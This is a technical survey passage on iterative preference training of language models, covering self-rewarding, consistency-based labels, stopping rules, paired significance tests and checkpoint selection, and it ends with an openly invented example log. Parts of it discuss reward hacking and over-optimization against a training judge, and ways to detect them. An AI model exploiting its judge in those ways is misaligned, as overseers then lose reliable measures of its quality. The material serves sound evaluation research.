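The self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) method trains the two judgments to agree and uses only the pairs on which they agree. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B.

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's explicit grades | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
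| Model's implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

Agreement explains only part of the result. When Zhou and colleagues repeated round 3 without training for agreement, the model still reached 22.69%, and without selecting pairs it reached 22.43%. Each version kept more than three fifths of that round's gain (own calculation). SCIR also averages several judging prompts and penalizes length.

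Agreement between two judges is most informative when they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they make identical mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time (own calculation). Training the judges to agree could therefore make agreement a weaker check. That did not happen with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where accuracy on the agreed pairs rose over the three rounds.

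Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare successive checkpoints instead. The current and previous models each rank five answers to every prompt by their implicit rewards. Kendall's τ measures the match between the two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts, and the loss mixes each pair with its reverse:

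$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

This has the same form as the DP3O loss, but $C$ is a single number for the whole round, so the method softens reliable labels as much as doubtful ones. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, everyday reasoning and mathematics.

| Model and source of labels | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
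|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3, outside judge with known answers | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama 2, self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2, outside judge with known answers | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Plain self-rewarding on Llama 3 had a consistency rate of 0.39 after round 1, below the 0.5 expected from random rankings. A fixed, hand-chosen value of $C$ gave almost all of CREAM's final advantage over self-rewarding on Llama 2, but only about a fifth of it on Llama 3 (own calculation). Softening the labels at all was enough to keep Llama 2, the weaker model, from collapsing.

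Measuring consistency between two checkpoints does not catch errors they share, because both can rank the same answers wrongly. CREAM's consistency rate rose to 0.92 after round 2, but its accuracy at ranking pairs did not exceed 70%.

### What the proof about self-rewarding covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated self-rewarding can make a model confident in its own most likely answer, $y_t^*(x)$. Its analysis begins with a measure of how unsure the model is:

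$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

If the most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the inverse of its probability is about 38,000 (own calculation). The first theorem shows that a single round on $n$ samples can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large relative to $n$. Failure on a prompt means that the model gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half.

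The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, it limits the share of prompts on which the top answer's probability is at most $1-\delta$ to

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-1/2}$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that both stay above zero, that β is small, and that the set of possible models contains the best policy for the penalized objective.

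The second term in the numerator shrinks exponentially with $T$, and the paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. The bound supports this less strongly than the exponential rate suggests, because additional rounds can lower it by at most half (own derivation). Since $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first.

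The theorem also does not guarantee that the top answer is correct. In the earlier two-answer example, two rounds raised the probability of the likelier answer from 60% to 84%. If the other answer was correct, the model became more confident and less accurate. The proof is therefore compatible with the collapse of Llama 2 under self-rewarding.

### How far checkable tasks limit the problem

An automatic checker removes much of the feedback loop, because its labels don't depend on a language model's preferences. The effect can be large. In the Llama 2 results, self-rewarding lowered average accuracy by 9 points in two rounds, while an outside judge that also used the known answers raised it by 10.

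The remaining errors are answers with a correct result but faulty reasoning. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Lucky guesses make up 20% of its correct answers. If it learns to solve 80% of the questions, that share falls to 6% (own calculation). Labels on these questions become more reliable as the model improves, the opposite of what happens with a judge the model can exploit.

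Very hard questions are the exception. If the model can solve only 10% of them, 69% of its correct answers are lucky guesses (own calculation). These questions also supply a growing share of the pairs in later rounds, because easy questions stop producing them. Checking the reasoning, or using questions without a short list of options, would reduce the problem.

Known answers do not guarantee steady progress either. With the outside judge, Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.4% to 80.8% in round 1, then fell to 76.0%. Wang, He and colleagues do not identify the cause. Even with correct labels, accuracy can decline for other reasons, such as falling likelihoods and lost skills.

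Many language model tasks have no checkable answer. For those, the closest substitute is a new set of human labels on the current checkpoint's answers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a gold model stood in for the human labelers. Their results support retraining the judge on all the labels collected so far, before the policy has moved too far to recover.

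## Deciding when to stop

Most published runs end after a number of rounds chosen in advance. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features inside other models, used two rounds of DPO. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) lists its two rounds in a table of settings, next to batch size and learning rate.

In other runs, the training budget sets the number of rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran plain self-rewarding for four rounds and their own temporal method for two, because each temporal round needs two training runs. Pang and colleagues describe a loop that continues until performance saturates, but they don't define how small a gain counts as saturation.

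| Run | Rounds | Best round | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, original | 4 | 4 | None |
| SPIN, re-run by Wang, Sun and colleagues | 5 | 3 | None |
| T-SPIN | 5 | 5 | None |
| SPPO on Mistral 7B | 3 | 3 | None |
| DNO, largest run | 6 | 6 on AlpacaEval 2, 2 on MT-Bench | None |
| Self-rewarding, re-run by Wang, Wang and colleagues | 4 | 4 on AlpacaEval 2, 3 on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench | Equal compute |
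| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 4 | 4 | Saturation, with no threshold |
| Plain iterative DPO in *TPMM-DPO*, 10% of labels flipped | 3 | 2 | None |

In most of these runs, the last round scored best, at least on the main benchmark. Scores in those runs had not yet fallen when the researchers stopped, which is weak evidence that they stopped at the right point. The final gains were often tiny. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues' third round added 0.5 points, or about six more correct answers out of 1,172 questions (own calculation).

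Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-IPO*, give a clearer rule. They train a text-to-video model and its reward model in turn, and they stop when outside measures no longer improve meaningfully, even if the reward model's score keeps rising. These measures are VBench (a public video benchmark), human comparisons and the reward model's agreement with human labels. On one model, an extra round raised the reward model's score but moved VBench only from 88.32 to 88.33. A round took two weeks on average on 128 GPUs, or about 43,000 GPU-hours (own calculation). The team must still judge which improvements are meaningful.

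### What each signal can show

No single measurement covers every way a run can go wrong.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the previous checkpoint | A round that made answers worse | Cycles |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Cycles and slow decline | Small changes once the model wins nearly always |
| Score from a held-out judge | Exploitation of the training judge | Errors that both judges share |
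| Gap between proxy and gold scores | Over-optimization | Declines in which both scores fall |
| KL from the initial model | Unusually large drift | Whether the drift helped |
| Answer length | Padding | Every other kind of reward hacking |
| Log-probability of fixed good answers | Falling likelihoods | Whether probability moved to equally good answers |
| Score gap within pairs | A fading training signal | Whether the current model is good |
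| Diversity | Answers growing alike | Whether accuracy has suffered |
| Tests of unrelated skills | Forgetting | Skills that no test covers |

The win rate against the previous checkpoint is the easiest measure to misread. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, each new model beats its predecessor at least 80% of the time, yet the fourth model is the same as the first. Comparing each model with the same fixed opponent reveals the cycle. If that opponent always gives the first model's answer, the four models win 50%, 90%, 20% and 50% of comparisons (own calculation). A team that keeps its checkpoints can also compare each new one with all the earlier ones.

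A fixed opponent becomes less useful for measuring progress as the model beats it more often. An improvement that raises a 50% win rate to 55% would raise a 90% win rate only to about 91.7% (own calculation, assuming the same change in log-odds). A long run may therefore need a stronger opponent partway through, and the team should then score the earlier checkpoints against the new opponent too.

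A run can decline without a growing gap between proxy and gold scores, the classic sign of over-optimization. *TPMM-DPO* reports that both the win rate and the training judge's score fell in the third round of plain iterative DPO, so a team watching only for a growing gap would have missed the decline.

Some signals are better evidence of how much the next round can help than of how good the current model is. In the self-rewarding run by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the score gap within pairs shrank ninefold, which left less to learn from in later rounds, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising. A shortage of usable pairs, as in Pang and colleagues' ARC-Challenge run, is a similar sign.

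The likelihood of good answers is also a poor signal for when to stop if used by itself. In the second round of the SPIN re-run by Wang, Sun and colleagues, nearly half of the pairs had a dataset answer with a higher implied reward but a lower log-probability than the model's own answer. The next round still produced the run's best average score.

Tests of unrelated skills are most useful for detecting forgetting. In the self-rewarding run, accuracy on science questions, school mathematics, factual questions and programming barely changed after round 2. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 36 at the start and 39 from round 2 onward (own calculation). These tests showed no sign of forgetting, but the scores were too similar to help choose between rounds 2, 3 and 4.

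Training can also be stopped when a detector flags reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such a detector to end reinforcement learning early on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than both a model from a full run with the same kind of reward model and a model trained with a KL penalty. This was a single reinforcement learning run, so the result doesn't show how well such a detector would work across rounds of DPO.

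### How many bad rounds to allow

A stopping rule needs a patience setting, the number of rounds in a row without improvement that ends the run. *MAPRO* (2025), a method for optimizing prompts, has a formal version. If $S_t$ is the validation score after round $t$, $P$ the patience and ε the smallest gain that counts, the run stops when

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,P}\big(S_{t-i+1} - S_{t-i}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

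The formula compares each round with the one before it, so it can miss an overall decline. With a patience of two and ε = 0, scores of 60, 55, 56, 50 and 51 never trigger a stop, because every second round shows a small gain. Comparing each round with the best score so far fixes this.

The SPIN re-run by Wang, Sun and colleagues shows why patience matters.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
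|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Best so far | 40.07 | 40.07 | 41.14 | 41.14 | 41.14 |
| Rounds since the best | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a patience of one, the run ends after round 2, and the team keeps the checkpoint from round 1, which scored 40.07. With a patience of two, the run continues past the drop in round 2, reaches 41.14 in round 3 and ends after round 5. The team keeps the checkpoint from round 3, which scored 1.07 points higher, but has to train for three more rounds.

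The dip in round 2 was a poor reason to stop. The average fell by 0.23 points because the score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell by 2.65, while the average of the other nine tasks rose slightly (own calculation). The decline after round 3 is more convincing, because MMLU fell from 57.74 to 53.59 over two rounds. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions cannot plausibly explain the drop.

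Other runs also recovered from an early dip. DNO's largest run fell from 10.8% to 9.0% in its first round but reached 33.1% by the sixth. In SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B, however, continuing after the dip gained almost nothing. The first two rounds both scored below the starting model's 8.73%, so a patience of two would have ended the run there, and the best later score was 8.93%.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested patience-based stopping in a simulated shared computing cluster. Most of the 200 simulated jobs were RLHF runs. Quality peaked partway through and then declined in 60% of the RLHF runs, and kept improving, with some noise, in the other 40%. Their rule stops a job after a set number of consecutive declines and keeps its best checkpoint. The table compares rules by the jobs they stopped.

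| Rule | Declining runs stopped, % | Healthy runs stopped, % |
|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed point, at 50% or 65% of the run | 100 | 64.5 |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3 | 24.7 |

The training loss was a poor signal for stopping because it levelled off at about the same time in healthy and declining runs. Stopping after a single decline ended 127 jobs instead of 93. The workload should contain about 96 declining runs, so at least 30 of the 127 were probably healthy (own calculation). A patience of four or more almost never stopped a job, because the simulation measured quality only every 15% of the run and few measurements remained after the peak.

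The same limit applies to short runs of DPO. In a three-round run, a patience of two can end training early only if both of the first two rounds fail to beat the starting model. Measuring quality within each round gives the rule more data. In the simulation, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% at the usual interval. However, these figures depend on how Zhang, Sun and colleagues drew their quality curves. Their declining runs have one clear peak, whereas SPIN's scores are uneven, and their simulated DPO jobs never decline.

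### Telling a decline from chance

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 prompts and a win rate between 50% and 60%, that is about 1.6 points. *TPMM-DPO* evaluated plain iterative DPO on two test sets of about this size, one from the helpfulness data used in training and one from UltraFeedback. The table treats the results of rounds 2 and 3 as independent samples (own calculation).

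| Test prompts | Round 1, % | Round 2, % | Round 3, % | Fall after round 2 | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 54.2 | 57.4 | 51.1 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

The fall on the helpfulness prompts is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The fall on UltraFeedback is 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 200 comparisons. The third round probably made the model worse, and the evidence comes mainly from prompts unlike its training data.

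The paper gives margins of 0.3 to 0.7 points for some of its win rates. These are too small to include the uncertainty from using only 1,000 prompts.

The independent-samples calculation is also wasteful. Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and some prompts are easy or hard for both. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the prompts on which the two results differ. If round 2 won and round 3 lost on $b$ prompts, and the reverse happened on $c$ prompts, the test statistic is

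$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A fall of 1.8 points on 1,000 prompts means that $b - c = 18$. If the results differ on 200 prompts, $z$ is 1.3, and the fall could still be chance. If they differ on only 80, $z$ is 2.0, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the results were independent, they would differ on about 480 prompts, and $z$ would be 0.8 (own calculations). The published win rates don't include $b$ and $c$, so only someone with the individual judgements can run the paired test.

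Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. Measuring a difference with a standard error of 1 point takes about 4,800 prompts with independent samples, and about 2,000 with paired samples if the two checkpoints' results differ on 20% of prompts (own calculation).

Neither test accounts for differences between training runs. A paired test can show that one run's third checkpoint is worse than its second, but another run with a different random seed might peak at a different round. Wolf and colleagues repeated most of their set-ups with eight seeds. Such repeats give much better evidence for a general statement such as "gains shrink after three rounds", but a team that only has to choose a checkpoint to release doesn't need them.

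### Choosing the best checkpoint

The highest test score from several rounds overstates that checkpoint's quality on average, because a checkpoint can score highest partly through lucky measurement error. If the checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.55 points, the highest of three scores will be too high by 1.3 points on average, and the highest of five by 1.8. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias. If half of the error variance is shared, the figures fall to 0.9 and 1.3 points (own calculations).

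Wang, Wang and colleagues report the best round of each method in their comparisons across models and judges. They choose from four rounds of plain self-rewarding but only two of their own temporal method, so the selection bias works slightly against their method. More often, researchers try more settings of the method they are proposing than of its competitors, which biases the comparison towards the new method.

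The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Pang and colleagues did this on GSM8K to choose the length of each round. They trained for up to 5,000 steps and used 1,000 held-out training problems to find the best stopping point. Then they trained again for that number of steps with the held-out problems included. They did not use the test set to make the choice, but the second training run nearly doubles the compute needed for a round.

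A benchmark used to decide when to stop is also no longer a neutral test. For a related reason, Yang, Yang and colleagues chose not to change their reward model to target the parts of VBench with room for improvement, because higher scores might not have meant better videos.

### Rolling back and averaging

If a round makes the model worse, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint. The team needs to save the training pairs and settings as well as the weights, so that someone can find out what went wrong. Repeating the round with the same judge and settings would probably give much the same result, so the second attempt should change something, such as the labels, the prompts or the learning rate.

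*Dual-IPO* applies a similar check to its judge, a reward model. After each update to the reward model, Yang, Yang and colleagues compare its rankings with human rankings. They keep the update only if agreement stays above 75% and the video model's VBench scores don't get worse. Checking the judge before it labels more rounds of data takes less work than repairing the policy later.

Waiting too long can make a rollback the only option, because a better judge may not repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise between continuing and restarting, which blends the weights with which the last round started and ended:

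$$\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k)} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}^{(k-1)} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}^{(k-1)}$$

At η = 1 the next round continues from the latest policy, and at η = 0 it discards the last round's changes.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints avoids having to pick a single round. The evidence for it is indirect, because *TPMM-DPO* used a simple average of earlier checkpoints as the reference model during training, not as the final model. The length-controlled win rate after round 3 was 31.6%, compared with 23.4% for the plain method, and the win rate on UltraFeedback was 57.2%, compared with 51.1%. A team can test an averaged model as one more candidate for release with little extra work, as long as it uses the selection prompts.

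### Theory on early stopping

The proof in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* implies that there would be no reason to stop if the judge were perfect and training were exact. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when to stop if the reward is wrong by a limited amount.

The analysis covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. A vector $\eta$ describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward, $J(\pi)$, is the dot product of $\eta$ and a vector of rewards. The angle θ between the proxy and true reward vectors measures how wrong the proxy is.

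Suppose a training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy reward then rises by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $R$ is the part of the proxy's reward vector that can distinguish between policies. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of φ + θ to the step. If that exceeds 90°, the step lowers the true reward. This happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, so training should stop before the first step for which

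$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \|R\|\sin\theta$$

Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below 17% of its largest possible value if θ is 10°, 50% if θ is 30°, and 87% if θ is 60° (own calculation). A team that has less trust in its judge should therefore assume a larger θ and stop earlier.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule picks the policy with the best worst-case reward along the training path, provided that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as training continues. If the gain doesn't shrink steadily, the rule may stop too early but still prevents a decline. Underestimating θ is more dangerous because the guarantee then fails.

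The rule was tested in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such decline, but it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. About four fifths of the experiments would not have declined anyway, so this is a lot of reward to give up unless a decline would be very harmful.

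The rule does not carry over directly to language models, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible answers and θ is unknown, although comparing the judge with expert ratings could give an estimate. Comparing the judge's score with how far the model has moved is still useful, and a round that moves the model a long way for a small gain in score deserves the most suspicion.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for over-optimization to repeated rounds in 2022. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of a total distance $d$, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, the predicted gain in gold score is

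$$R(d) = d\,\big(a - b\log d + b\log k\big)$$

The peak then lies $k$ times as far from the starting model as it does with one round (own derivation). The formula assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances add, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when $k$ is large. It also assumes a new reward model in each round, trained on fresh human feedback. If the same judge is used throughout, the peak should be no farther from the starting model than with one round.

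### A sample log

The following log is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Before training, the team wrote down these rules:

- The main score is the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 selection prompts, with the same word limit for both models and a judge that labels no training pairs.
- A round counts as an improvement if it beats the best score so far by at least 1 point. The run ends after two rounds in a row without improvement, or after five rounds in total.
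- The run ends at once if mathematics accuracy on 1,000 problems is lower than the starting model's, with $z$ above 2 in a paired test. The team then discards that checkpoint.
- The other measurements help to explain a result but cannot end the run.
- The team releases the best remaining checkpoint and reports its score on 1,000 new prompts, which it uses only once.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
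|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model, % | 50.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Win rate against the previous checkpoint, % | – | 57.0 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Training judge's average score | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics, % correct | 62.0 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 58.1 |
| KL from the starting model | 0 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Log-probability of fixed good answers | −120 | −118 | −121 | −134 |
| Decision | – | Continue | Continue | Stop, keep round 2 |

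In round 3, the training judge's score rose again and the new checkpoint narrowly beat the previous one, so a team watching only those numbers would have continued. But the main score fell by 1.5 points. The round 2 checkpoint won on 105 prompts where the round 3 checkpoint did not, and the reverse was true on 90, which gives $z$ = 1.1. The drop could therefore be chance, and the patience rule would have allowed another round.

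The team stopped the run because of the mathematics test. The round-3 checkpoint failed 96 problems that the starting model had solved, and solved 57 that the starting model had failed ($z$ = 3.2). The KL divergence had nearly doubled since round 2 and the fixed good answers had become much less likely, so falling likelihoods may have caused the decline. The team discarded round 3 and tested the round-2 checkpoint on the new prompts. They reported its 59.6% win rate on those prompts instead of the 61.0% they had used to select it.
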